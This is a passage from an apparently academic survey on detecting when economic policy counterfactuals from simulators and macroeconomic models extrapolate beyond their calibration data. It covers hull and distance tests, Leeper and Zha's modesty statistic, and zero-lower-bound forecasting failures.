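**Nearest neighbours.** Measuring the distance to the closest observation avoids this problem with gaps in the middle of the data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed such a measure for environmental maps, which often extend to regions where nobody has taken samples. They divide each variable by its standard deviation, multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, and find the distance to the nearest observation. They then divide this distance by the average distance between observations to get a dissimilarity index. To set a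 limit, they calculate the index for each observation using only observations from other cross-validation folds, and take the 95th percentile of these values.

With equal weights, the proposed tax and subsidy have an index of 0.68. Each observed policy, compared with the other three, has an index of 0.57, so the proposal is slightly outside the limit. It looked far more extreme under the Mahalanobis distance because that measure also depends on the direction of the departure.

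Meyer and Pebesma also checked whether their limit predicts error. In 972 simulations, they constructed an environmental variable across Europe from climate records, so that they knew its true value everywhere, and fitted a model to between 25 and 100 sample points. The model's actual error was on average almost equal to its error on held-back samples inside the limit, and considerably larger outside it. This is good evidence that distance can help predict error, although the variable was a smooth function of climate, and an economy may have thresholds.

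They also give a reason not to rely on a model's own uncertainty instead. In their example, the prediction intervals of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, stay equally wide however far the prediction is from the data. Disagreement among other kinds of models, or the variance of predictions from an emulator (a fast statistical approximation of a simulator), may work better, but this depends on how the modeller built them.

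A single nearby observation could be a fluke, so it helps to count how many there are. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for Meyer and Pebesma's method, defines local density as the number of observations within the limit. In *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (2025), Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues found in simulations that predictions tend to be better where this density is higher, and that it adds information to the distance to the nearest observation.

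**Density ratios.** A simulator produces a whole population of agents, each with its own wage and prices, so for conditions the analyst has to compare two distributions. A density ratio divides how common a condition is under the candidate policy by how common it was in the data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration records come from households with falling wages, and under the policy half of all households would have falling wages. Each of those 20 records then has a weight of 0.50/0.02, or 25, and each of the other 980 has a weight of 0.50/0.98, or 0.51. The effective sample size is

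(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 12,755 ≈ 78

For this policy, the 1,000 records carry about as much information as 78 records from the population that the policy would create.

This formula fails in the worst case, when the data contain no households of a kind that the policy would produce. Suppose half of households would have falling wages and no record did. All 1,000 records then have a weight of 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the same as if the data covered every household. The analyst can detect this by checking the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.5 here because the data cover only half of the households. Estimating the two densities is also hard in practice with more than a few variables.

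### Counterfactuals about democracy

King and Zeng applied the hull test and the Gower distance to one of the most common questions in political science, the effect of democracy. They used a well-known dataset that records each country's trade, infant mortality, military size, population density, legislative effectiveness and degree of democracy in each year. They changed only the degree of democracy in each record and tested whether the result was still inside the hull.

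Some results match common sense. Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, just before it became one, is inside the hull, and about a quarter of the data are nearby. Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 is outside, with essentially no data nearby. Over the whole dataset, most of the larger changes require extrapolation:

| Change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Data nearby, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
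| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |

For the 5,814 country-years in the first two rows combined, only 28.4% of the changes are inside the hull. The last row is the most relevant to policy design. Moving an autocracy to partial instead of full democracy raises the share inside the hull from 17.6% to 61.8%, so the data may be informative about a more modest version of the same reform.

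These figures do not depend on which outcome a researcher wants to predict, because both tests use only the explanatory variables. The tests are therefore widely applicable, but they cannot show whether the predictions are wrong. In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, King and Zeng (2007) examined the predictions of a published model of peacebuilding after 122 civil wars, by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. On average, only 1.3% of the data were near the changes that the model was meant to evaluate. King and Zeng added one term to let the effect of a United Nations mission vary with the length of the war, and the two versions fitted the data about equally well. In the original, missions help most after short wars, whereas in the altered version they help most after wars of about ten years and their effect after short wars is not statistically significant.

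### Is the hull test too strict?

Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008) that the tests are too conservative. They simulated data with randomly assigned treatment, so the treated and untreated groups came from the same population and comparing them should have been safe. Many of the comparisons still fell outside the hull, and more did so when there were fewer observations or more variables. They proposed counting a prediction as extrapolation only if it lies outside the support of the population, meaning all the values that could occur, whether or not the sample contains them.

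In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) replied that researchers almost never know the population and have to assume it. If the data are 0, 1 and 3 and a researcher assumes a Poisson distribution, which allows any whole number from zero up, then 200 is within the support. If the researcher assumes a normal distribution, every number is within the support and nothing is extrapolation. King and Zeng also reran the simulation and measured how far each observation was from its closest match in the other group. This distance grew in the same circumstances in which fewer points were inside the hull, so they concluded that the test had correctly detected sparse data. With ten variables, each divided into ten intervals, it would take 10 billion observations to put one in every cell.

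King and Zeng had also answered a similar complaint from Sambanis and Doyle, that small datasets always fail. In a survey experiment with 942 observations, they found 98.7% of the comparisons inside the hull. The share fell to 78.7% with a random 122 of the observations, and was still 50% with only 22. The result depends on how the data are arranged as well as on the number of observations.

King and Zeng's argument is more convincing for optimized policies. A policy designer does not draw its proposals from the population of past policies, so knowing that population would not make the proposals safe. But their critics are right that with many variables, failing the test becomes so common that failure is not very informative.

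### When nearly everything is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took numerical features that a neural network had computed from a million training images and tested whether new images were inside the hull. The share inside fell from 90% with 10 of the features to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

A policy with many levers has many chances to be extreme in at least one of them. If each lever independently has a 90% chance of avoiding the outer part of its range, two levers both avoid it 81% of the time, but thirty all avoid it only 4% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) describes the geometric version, in which most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a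 ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the observations unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, or about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Economic datasets have far fewer observations, and a simulator can easily have 100 variables once the analyst counts conditions as well as levers.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor predictions, since image classifiers do very well on images outside it. But those images came from the same source as the training images, and were outside the hull only because an image can be slightly unusual in so many ways. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant but limited. A policy chosen by a search may be much further out, so with many levers the useful measure is how far outside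 the hull the policy lies, compared with ordinary observations.

To judge whether a candidate policy is unusually far from the calibration data, the analyst can leave out each observed policy in turn and measure its distance from the rest, as Meyer and Pebesma do to set their limit. If 95 of 100 past policies each lie outside the hull of the other 99, a candidate outside the hull is not unusual for that reason alone. It is unusual if it lies three times as far from its nearest neighbour as any past policy did from its own.

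The analyst can also use fewer variables. Seven tax rates might be reduced to two numbers, the average tax rate and the marginal rate that most earners face, if there is good economic reason to think these determine how people respond. Automatic methods of compressing data are riskier. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight of them to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is inside the hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional pictures made many of them appear to lie inside it.

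Balestriero and colleagues found that the difficulty of the test depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so adding variables that never vary independently does not make it harder to pass for policies that follow the old pattern. If seven tax rates have always risen and fallen together in fixed proportions, the data lie on a line, and a new policy in the same proportions can easily be inside the hull. But changing one rate on its own, even slightly, puts the policy outside the hull, even if there are thousands of years of data.

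### From distance to the gain at stake

A large distance does not always mean a large error. If the subsidy in the earlier example barely affects the outcome, it matters little that nobody has combined it with a low tax. Giving the subsidy a tenth of the tax's weight lowers the proposal's dissimilarity index from 0.68 to 0.20, well inside the range for the observed policies.

The right weights are hard to know. Taxes and subsidies rose together in the data, so a model can attribute much of the subsidy's effect to the tax, or the reverse, and fit almost equally well. A policy instrument that matters only at high settings will also look unimportant in data from low ones. Weights from a fitted model can therefore make a dangerous policy look close to the data. A useful check is to see whether the verdict changes when the weights are equal.

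For a decision about policy, it is more direct to ask how much of the promised benefit depends on leaving the data. Let S be a policy's score in the simulator. The extrapolated share of a gain is

(S(chosen policy) − S(best policy inside the calibrated range)) / (S(chosen policy) − S(today's policy))

Calculating the share of the predicted gain that comes from leaving the calibrated range takes one extra search, confined to that range. In Simulator A, revenue is 0.352 today, 0.388 at a 45% tax rate (the best within the range) and 0.535 at 80% (the best overall). The share is (0.535 − 0.388)/(0.535 − 0.352), or about 80%. The numerator is also the revenue the government would give up, according to the simulator, by staying within the range.

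The extrapolated share of the gain can be large even when the policy is close to the data. If Simulator A's designer could set the income tax no higher than 50%, the policy would be only five points outside the data, yet 48% of its projected gain would come from those five points. Conversely, suppose the designer keeps the income tax at 45% and taxes playing cards at ten times the highest past rate, which adds 0.001 to projected revenue. That policy is very far from the data by most measures, but less than 3% of its gain is extrapolated.

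Simulator B's designer would choose a tax of 50%, and about 10% of the projected gain would come from raising the tax above 45%. A government using B could stop at 45% and lose very little. A government using A has a harder choice, because stopping at 45% means giving up most of the projected gain.

The extrapolated share does not measure how much could go wrong, since it is 81% for Simulator A's policy even if Simulator B is right and the policy would lose revenue. The share also depends on the current tax rate. For a government whose rate is 20% today, the share for moving to 80% in Simulator A is 43%, although the policy and the data are the same, because more of the gain comes from the rise to 45%. The extrapolated revenue is 0.147 in both cases, so it should be reported alongside the share.

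Using either number also means assuming that the simulator's responses inside the calibrated range come from data. In the AI Economist they do not, so the whole gain depends on assumptions.

When a policy is too far from the data, King and Zeng suggest reporting the extra uncertainty, collecting observations closer to the policy, finding a theory that rules out some of the competing models, testing other predictions of the theory that are closer to the data, or asking about a less distant policy. The modesty statistic is meant to assess whether people would recognize the policy as a break with the past and change their expectations, which none of the distance measures can show. It compares the policy's projected effect with the usual variation under the existing regime.

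## Checking whether people would see a change of regime

A policy can use familiar settings and still be unusual in its timing. If a central bank normally cuts its interest rate in a slowdown, keeping the rate unchanged through one is new behaviour, even though the rate itself is familiar. People who notice may conclude that the bank now follows a different rule and change their plans. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) worked out when a forecast can safely ignore this reaction. They define a policy regime as the rule that policy follows, together with the usual random departures from it.

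### How people infer the regime

In Leeper and Zha's model, a central bank sets the monthly growth of the money supply under one of two regimes. Money grows by about 3% a year on average in the low-growth regime and 13% in the high-growth one. The regimes switch at random, and the low one lasts 30 years on average and the high one 10. People know all this but cannot observe which regime they are in. They see only how fast money has grown, and each month's figure includes a random surprise.

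They therefore use Bayes' rule each month, multiplying the odds of the high-growth regime by how many times as likely that month's money growth was under that regime as under the low-growth one. Suppose people start out 98% sure of the low-growth regime, and money growth then exceeds its usual path every month by two-thirds of a standard deviation. In the model's equations, growth like this is only 1.2 to 1.25 times as likely under the high-growth regime, so no single month changes their beliefs much. But after about a year and a half, the two regimes look equally likely, and after four years people give the low-growth regime a probability of only 4%.

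Leeper and Zha divide the effect of a policy into two parts. The direct effect is what would happen if people's beliefs about the regime stayed the same. The expectations-formation effect is the additional change that occurs when people revise those beliefs and behave differently. A linear forecasting model fitted to one regime can predict only the direct effect.

### The modesty statistic

Let C₀ be the effect of a one-standard-deviation policy surprise on output in the same period, C₁ its effect one period later, and so on. These are called impulse responses. If a policy requires surprises ε₁ to ε_K, measured in standard deviations, its direct effect in period K is the sum of each surprise multiplied by the response that matches its age. Ordinary surprises are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of their combined effect is the square root of the sum of the squared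 responses. The modesty statistic divides one by the other:

η* = (C₀ε_K + C₁ε_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

Leeper and Zha count a policy as modest if this value is well within the range −2 to 2. Ordinary surprises produce a value outside that range only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a surprise of one standard deviation raises output by 0.2% in the same quarter, 0.4% in each of the next two and 0.2% in the fourth. A gradual policy of 1.5-standard-deviation surprises every quarter for a year raises output in the fourth quarter by 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1.8%. The usual variation is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.63%, so the statistic is 2.8. A brief policy puts the same total into one surprise of 6 standard deviations in the first quarter. It raises output in the fourth quarter by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2%, so the statistic is 1.9.

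| Modesty statistic for output | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual policy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Brief policy | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The verdict depends on the horizon, so an analyst has to choose one that suits the decision.

### Small and persistent, or large and brief

Leeper and Zha made the same comparison in their model over four years. The table gives their results for output, in standard deviations of the direct effect. The last row comes from the working-paper version, Leeper and Zha (2002).

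| Monthly surprises | Circumstances | Modesty statistic | Expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 for 48 months | Regimes far apart | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 for 4 months | Regimes far apart | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.33 for 48 months | Regimes far apart | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 0.67 for 48 months | High-growth regime lasts only a year | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| 0.67 for 48 months | Regimes close together | 3.32 | −0.06 |
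| 0.2 for 48 months | People already believe in the high-growth regime | 1.04 | −2.01 |

The first two policies have the same total size. A linear model predicts that the small, persistent one will raise output substantially, but the change in people's expectations lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels the rise. The large, brief one quickly makes people almost certain that the regime has changed, but they return to their earlier view once the surprises stop. Very little of the disturbance remains after four years, although a forecast for the first few months would have been unreliable.

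Persistence matters so much in this formula because a constant surprise of size a, repeated for K periods, can raise the statistic to as much as a × √K. A surprise of 0.3 standard deviations is barely noticeable in one month, but if it recurs every month, it can bring the statistic to 2 in 45 months.

A high value can also be a false alarm. When Leeper and Zha used regimes loosely based on American data, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year, the persistent policy still scored 3.32, but expectations hardly mattered. They therefore call an immodest value necessary but not sufficient for the Lucas critique to matter.

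As they acknowledge, even "necessary" is too strong unless people are confident in the current regime to begin with. In the last row of the table, people lack that confidence. The policy looks modest, but it slowly leads them to believe that the low-growth regime is back, and this change in belief affects output about twice as much as the policy does directly. An analyst can check for this problem by computing the statistic for the surprises of the past few years.

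### Decisions of the Federal Reserve

Leeper and Zha then fitted a six-variable model of the American economy to monthly data from 1959 to 1998. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%, and they asked what would happen if it stayed there for four years. The model forecast a falling rate, so holding it steady meant repeated surprise tightening, averaging 1.5 standard deviations in the third year and over 2 in the fourth. The statistic was −7.1 for output, −4.5 for prices and 6.7 for unemployment. A range check would have passed this policy because the rate would have stayed at 8.20%.

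Several policies that the Federal Reserve might realistically have considered were modest. In late 1990 it cut the rate, which reached 6.91% by January. Raising the rate to 8.95% instead would have scored at most 1.5 on any of the three outcomes, but in the model it increased the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%. A modest policy can therefore have a large effect. These cases do not test whether modest policies are easier to forecast, because nobody observed the effects of the tighter policy. The evidence that they are comes from the simulations.

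The threshold also leaves room for judgement. For the actual surprises of 1990 to 1994, the statistic was −1.96 for output, −1.76 for prices and 1.94 for unemployment. Leeper and Zha treat these values as a warning that beliefs may have shifted in the working paper, but say in the published article that the check gave no warning signal. They trusted their 1994 forecasts in both versions, pointing out in the working paper that the economy's estimated responses had stayed stable and that the surprises had no consistent direction.

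The result depends heavily on what counts as a surprise. In a companion paper, *Empirical Analysis of Policy Interventions* (2002), Leeper and Zha treated the whole fall in interest rates after September 1990 as a series of surprises. The model then predicted double-digit growth and inflation, and the statistic for output was 19. Much of the actual fall was probably the Federal Reserve's usual response to a weak economy, which people would have expected. A new policy should therefore be compared with what the old rule would have prescribed in the same conditions.

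### Scoring a whole path

The modesty statistic covers one outcome at one date. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramirez (2021), in *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs*, proposed a single score for a whole hypothetical path. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the shocks that the path requires with the shocks that the model ordinarily expects. The discussion-paper version, Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), gives the formula:

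D = ½ × (tr Σ + μᵀμ − n − ln det Σ)

Here μ is the list of average shocks on the path, Σ is their covariance matrix, and n is the number of shocks, one for each variable in each period. In an ordinary forecast the shocks average zero and are independent with variance 1, so D is 0. Because a raw divergence is hard to interpret, they convert it into the bias of a coin:

q = ½ × (1 + √(1 − e^(−2D/n)))

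The path then differs from an ordinary forecast as much as n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q differ from n tosses of a fair coin. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical decision at the end of 2019 to cut the American interest rate to 1% and keep it there for two years. They got a q of 0.83, which they call unlikely but not completely implausible. It rose to 1 when they removed all uncertainty about the interest rate and the other shocks, because the formula also counts unusual certainty as a departure from the ordinary forecast.

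If a path changes only the average shocks, D is half the sum of their squares. D is then 10.7 for Leeper and Zha's persistent policy and 128 for their brief one, so the coins have biases of 0.80 and 0.999. The brief policy looks much less plausible, yet the persistent one did far more damage to the four-year forecast. D also doesn't depend on the order or direction of the shocks. Surprises that alternate up and down for 48 months have the same D as 48 upward ones of the same size, although they would give people much less reason to suspect a new regime. D is a good measure of how strange a path is, but it can miss the patterns from which people would learn a new rule.

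### When people know the new rule

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, assume the opposite, that people understand the new rule from the first day. An older method imitates a new rule with a fresh surprise in every period, so people keep expecting the old rule. McKay and Wolf instead combine several shocks in the first period. Some are news about later policy, such as a central bank's promise about future interest rates (forward guidance). Both actual policy and the policy people expect then follow the new rule.

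Suppose a new rule would lower the interest rate by one point this year and half a point next year. Past data show that a one-point cut for this year alone raises this year's output by 0.4%, and that news of a one-point cut next year raises it by 0.2%. The new rule should then raise output this year by 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%. The older method would give only 0.4%, because it treats next year's cut as a surprise.

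McKay and Wolf prove that this procedure gives the same answer as a real change of rule if the economy is linear and people respond only to policy's current and expected settings. The second condition fails if a policy decision also reveals information that only the government has. Because it assumes linearity, the method is suitable for changes in how policy responds to booms and recessions, but much less so for changes in the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target. A permanent move from a 40% tax to an 80% tax would also change the long-run state.

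The method also needs evidence about shocks with many different time patterns. With two well-known series of monetary shocks, McKay and Wolf could closely reproduce several alternative rules, but not a fixed interest rate. *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) points out that the existing estimates concern short-term interest rates, which is enough to evaluate changes in near-term policy, but that more persistent changes require a structural model to extrapolate from those estimates. A policy can therefore leave the calibrated range through its duration as well as its level.

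*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) is also cautious about imitating a lasting policy with a series of surprises, arguing that people would more naturally see a large, persistent change as a deliberate change of policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* follows McKay and Wolf in releasing all the policy news in the first period.

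### Adapting the statistic to a learned tax rule

Leeper and Zha designed the modesty statistic for linear models, in which a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. Most simulators with agents are not linear, so they have no single set of impulse responses. An analyst could instead draw many tax changes like those of the past, run the simulator with each, and use the standard deviation of the results as the statistic's denominator. The numerator would be the difference between the results of the learned rule and the old rule under the same economic conditions.

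The tax in Simulator A is 40% today. Suppose that past tax rates typically differed from what people expected by five points, a change that moves revenue by about 0.037. Raising the tax to 80% adds 0.183 to revenue, so the statistic is 0.183/0.037, or about 5, which is a clear warning. At 50% the statistic is only 1.8, even though that rate is also outside the calibrated range, so the statistic cannot replace the distance measures.

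Checking revenue alone can also be badly misleading. In Simulator A, a 98.4% tax raises the same revenue as today's 40%, so the statistic for revenue is zero even though reported income is about 28 standard deviations below its current level. The analyst should check several outcomes and the tax rate itself. Leeper and Zha's companion paper likewise requires both the policy and its effects to stay within two standard deviations of past experience.

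Tax reforms are also rare. Leeper and Zha had almost 40 years of monthly data, but a country may have had only ten comparable reforms. Even if the sizes of these reforms are normally distributed and their effects are known exactly, ten observations leave the standard deviation so uncertain that a reform calculated to be 2 standard deviations in size could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9.

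The hardest part to adapt is how people learn about the regime. The government publishes a new tax law, so people do not have to infer it from years of tax bills. Leeper and Zha leave announcements out of their analysis, but note in the working paper that a credible announcement could have large effects on expectations even when the direct effects are small. People are more likely to be unsure whether a published law will last than what it says. The two hidden regimes would then be a tax that stays and one that a later government repeals.

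Simulators such as the AI Economist leave out uncertainty about whether a tax will last, since their workers relearn under each tax schedule as if it were permanent. An analyst could instead train one group of agents to expect the tax to last and another to expect repeal after five years, then compare the results. Business owners in the second group might postpone taking profits until the tax is repealed. If most of the projected gain disappears when agents expect repeal, the policy depends on people believing that the tax is permanent.

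## What happened to macroeconomic models at the zero lower bound

Central banks usually respond to a recession by cutting their short-term interest rate. They cannot cut it far below zero, a limit called the zero lower bound, because people would rather hold cash, which pays nothing, than lend at a clear loss. Japan reached this limit in 1995. The US Federal Reserve's target stayed at zero for seven years, from January 2009 to December 2015 (Debortoli, Galí and Gambetti, 2020, *On the Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Zero Lower Bound Constraint*). Economists had fitted their models mostly to decades with much higher rates, so these years are a rare chance to compare the models' extrapolations with what happened.

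### A limit that the models left out

A linear model lets the interest rate fall below zero. Suppose a central bank sets its rate at 4% in normal times, cuts it by 1.5 points for each point that inflation is below target, and cuts it by half a point for each percent that output is below normal. In a slump with inflation one point too low and output 8% too low, this rule gives 4 − 1.5 − 4 = −1.5%. A linear model uses that negative rate, which supports spending. A model with the bound uses zero instead, so its slump is deeper. As with Simulators A and B, the two models can hardly be distinguished using data from years when rates were well above zero.

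Economists knew about the bound but thought it would rarely matter. In 2000, David Reifschneider and John Williams estimated that, with a 2% inflation target, the American policy rate would be near zero about 5% of the time, typically for four quarters at a time. After the financial crisis, they and two colleagues returned to the question in *Have We Underestimated the Likelihood and Severity of Zero Lower Bound Events?* (Chung, Laforte and colleagues, 2011), which started six models from conditions at the end of 2007 and simulated the next five years many times. The first three models in the table describe the decisions of households and firms, while the others are mainly statistical. The last column uses only shocks from 1984 to 2007, an unusually calm period.

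| Model | Rate reaches zero by end of 2012 | Stays there a year | Stays there two years | Reaches zero, calm-period shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRB/US | 3% | 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| EDO | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
| Smets–Wouters | 19% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
| Laubach–Williams | 9% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Vector autoregression with changing parameters | 9% | 4% | 1% | – |
| GARCH (shock sizes vary over time) | 29% | 12% | 3% | – |

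The seven years that interest rates spent at zero were a bigger surprise than their fall to zero. Several models implied a reasonable chance that rates would reach zero, but none implied more than a 3% chance that they would stay there for two years.

Chung and colleagues trace the error to several causes. Data from the calm period made large shocks look rarer than they were. Most earlier studies also treated the models' parameters as known. Allowing for uncertainty about parameters and unobserved quantities raised the chance of a two-year spell at the zero lower bound from 1% to 5% in the Laubach–Williams model. Some models also held the economy's long-run real interest rate constant, which rules out one reason for rates to stay low. Even after adding data up to mid-2010, which included the crisis, no model put the chance of a two-year spell above 5% in simulations starting from 2007.

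In conference slides, Chung and colleagues concluded that the likelihood and severity of zero lower bound events had been underestimated, unless the crisis was a once-a-century event. A crisis that rare could simply have been bad luck, but they also cite an international review that estimated four or five financial crises a century in each country. American data from 1945 to 2007 contained no comparable crisis, so data from more countries would have been a better guide to the risk than a longer American record.

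### The forward guidance puzzle

With rates at zero, central banks tried to raise spending by promising to keep rates low in the future. Standard models predicted that such promises would have extremely large effects. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, reports a calculation by Carlstrom, Fuerst and Paustian in which a 4% rate cut lasting eight quarters immediately raises annualized inflation by about 50%. Economists call these implausible effects the forward guidance puzzle.

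In these models, a promise to keep interest rates low starts a feedback loop. The promise lowers the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so households spend sooner. Firms then face higher costs and raise their prices, which raises expected inflation and lowers the real rate again. In normal times the central bank stops this loop by raising its rate by more than inflation has risen, but it cannot do so while it keeps a promise to hold the rate fixed.

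Wieland (2017), in *Are Negative Supply Shocks Expansionary at the Zero Lower Bound?*, sets out a simple version of the standard model, which comes down to two equations:

- spending today = the sum over all future years of (normal real rate − expected real rate)
- inflation today = κ × the discounted sum of future spending

Here spending is measured as a percentage above normal, and κ measures how strongly prices respond to it. The table applies these equations to a promise to keep the rate one percentage point below normal, with spending and inflation returning to normal once the promised period ends. It uses Wieland's illustrative values of 0.35 for κ and 2% a year for the discount rate.

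| Length of promise | Spending today, if inflation did not respond | Spending today, with the loop | Inflation today, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +1% | +1.1% | +0.2 points |
| 2 years | +2% | +2.5% | +0.8 points |
| 4 years | +4% | +8.8% | +4.3 points |
| 8 years | +8% | +92% | +52 points |

The loop barely matters for a one-year promise, but lengthening the promise from four years to eight multiplies its effect on spending by about ten. A policy designer that chose the promise's length to maximize output would pick the longest one allowed.

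### Harrison's experiments

Harrison used a version of the modesty statistic (a policy's projected effect relative to the usual variation) to assess whether people would see such promises as a change of regime. The model was a variant of Smets–Wouters, fitted to American data from 1984 to 2008, in which the central bank can release news about its rate up to three years ahead. The test computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from zero of a promise's effects on inflation and GDP growth in the quarter of the announcement, based on the effects that ordinary policy news would have. Harrison counts a promise as immodest if the p-value is below 0.05, which means that ordinary news would have effects this unusual less than 5% of the time.

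| Promise made at the start of 2009 | p-value, news about the promised quarters only | p-value, news about all twelve quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points below forecast for one year | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.125% for one year | 0.0008 | 0.037 |
| 0.125% for two years | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.125% for three years | about 0 | about 0 |

Only the small, short cut passes. Most earlier studies had used the method in the middle column, which produces the most extreme results.

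The two versions of the two-year promise have identical interest rates for two years and very similar ones in the third, but output rises by about 6% at its peak in one and about 1% in the other. In the version with the smaller effect, the news covers all twelve quarters, and people expect rates slightly above the original forecast in the third and fourth years, which offsets much of the stimulus. A large part of the projected effect therefore depends on the rates people expect after the two years the promise covers.

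Harrison then searched for versions of each promise that would just pass, with a p-value of 0.05. For the three-year promise, the effects on growth and inflation shrank from what Harrison calls "truly incredible" to ordinary sizes. But the policy also changed, with the rate rising sharply in the twelfth quarter and exceeding the original forecast from the fourteenth. The results are sensible for this modified policy, but they leave open what a firm three-year promise would do.

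Adjusting a policy to pass the test can make its effect larger. When Harrison adjusted the two-year promise with news about all twelve quarters, the initial effect on inflation roughly doubled. The original promise had failed the test partly because inflation rose unusually little for the rise in output.

The verdict also depends on the analyst's choices. When the test uses outcomes four quarters after the announcement, by which time the initial boom has mostly faded, the one-year promise passes for many sets of outcomes and the two-year promise passes for one. In a variant of the model where the central bank does not adjust its rate gradually, a three-year promise of low rates passes easily, with a p-value of 0.31, even though it causes a long fall in growth and inflation when it should raise both. That variant fits past data much worse than the main model, so it also gives a poor description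 of ordinary policy, which the test depends on.

### Changing the model

Other economists tried to repair the model itself. One proposal is to assume that people do not fully believe the promise. Harrison cites work with Haberis and Waldron in which even a little doubt can greatly reduce the response. In the simple model above, suppose people think there is a 10% chance each year that the central bank will abandon its promise and return to normal policy. The effect of the eight-year promise on spending then falls from 92% to 49%.

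Discounting addresses a different weakness. In the spending equation, a one-year, one-point cut in the real rate raises spending today by 1% whether it comes next year or in twenty years. If households instead discount future real rates by 10% a year, the effect of the eight-year promise falls to 62%. Doubt about the promise reduces the effect more because it also makes firms more cautious about raising prices. Both changes help, but at these settings neither stops the loop, since the effect still grows at an increasing rate as the promise lengthens.

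The standard model also assumes that everyone can borrow freely. Econbrowser's *Just how helpful is inflation?* points out that when consumers and the government borrow at different rates, no single real interest rate applies to everyone. Households that cannot borrow at all cannot spend next year's income today, however low rates are. They may still spend more if the boom raises their wages, so whether including them weakens the overall effect depends on whose incomes rise.

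These repairs can all make the response to a promise more reasonable, so a reasonable response is weak evidence for any one of them. A repaired model also needs to predict something else correctly. Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, whose work Harrison describes, compared the fall in long-term interest rates in their simulation with the actual fall on days when the Federal Reserve made major announcements. The simulated fall was somewhat larger, so they made the simulated promise lower long-term rates by a realistic amount.

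### Does a harmful shock raise output?

The same loop leads to the stranger prediction that output rises when firms become less productive for a few years. Their costs rise, so people expect higher inflation. If the interest rate is stuck, the real rate falls and households spend more. With Wieland's values, a 1% fall in productivity that lasts four years immediately raises output by 4.3%. In normal times the central bank would raise its rate and output would fall. An optimizer that maximized output in this model at the bound would favour policies that make firms less productive.

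Government spending affects inflation the same way lower productivity does, so the model's well-known prediction that even wasteful spending is powerful at the bound depends on the same mechanism.

In the Smets–Wouters model, destroying 1% of the capital stock raises output by almost 2% if interest rates stay fixed. Wieland tested this kind of prediction with the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011, when the country's interest rate was near zero. Forecasters raised their inflation predictions and long-term interest rates fell, consistent with the theory, but industrial production dropped 6.4% in a month and forecasters cut their prediction for 2011 GDP growth by 1.2 percentage points. The test is less decisive because the disaster also caused power cuts and shortages of parts, so many firms could not have met extra demand.

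Wieland also studied unexpected falls in world oil production. At the bound, these raised expected inflation in Japan but lowered industrial production by up to 0.6% and raised unemployment. The estimated contraction was at least as large as in normal times, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. Garin, Lester and Sims (2016), in *Are Supply Shocks Contractionary at the ZLB?*, likewise found that improvements in productivity raised American output more at the bound than in normal times, the opposite of what the models predicted.

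Newer evidence supports the model. Miyamoto, Nguyen and Sergeyev (2026), in *How Oil Shocks Propagate*, measured oil shocks by how much oil futures prices moved on days when OPEC, the group of major oil exporters, announced production plans. A shock that raised the oil price by 10% lowered Japanese industrial production by over 1% after a year in normal times but raised it by about 1% at the bound. They found a similar reversal in the United States. When they used Wieland's type of oil shock, the difference was not statistically significant, which they suggest is because those shocks barely move the oil price.

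Miyamoto and colleagues describe a separate check that gives a similar result. Bjørnland, Cross and Hölz used McKay and Wolf's method to calculate how American industry would respond to oil shocks if the central bank did not react. The contraction became weaker or turned into an expansion, depending on how they measured the shocks. This is encouraging for methods that predict the effects of an unfamiliar policy by combining estimated responses.

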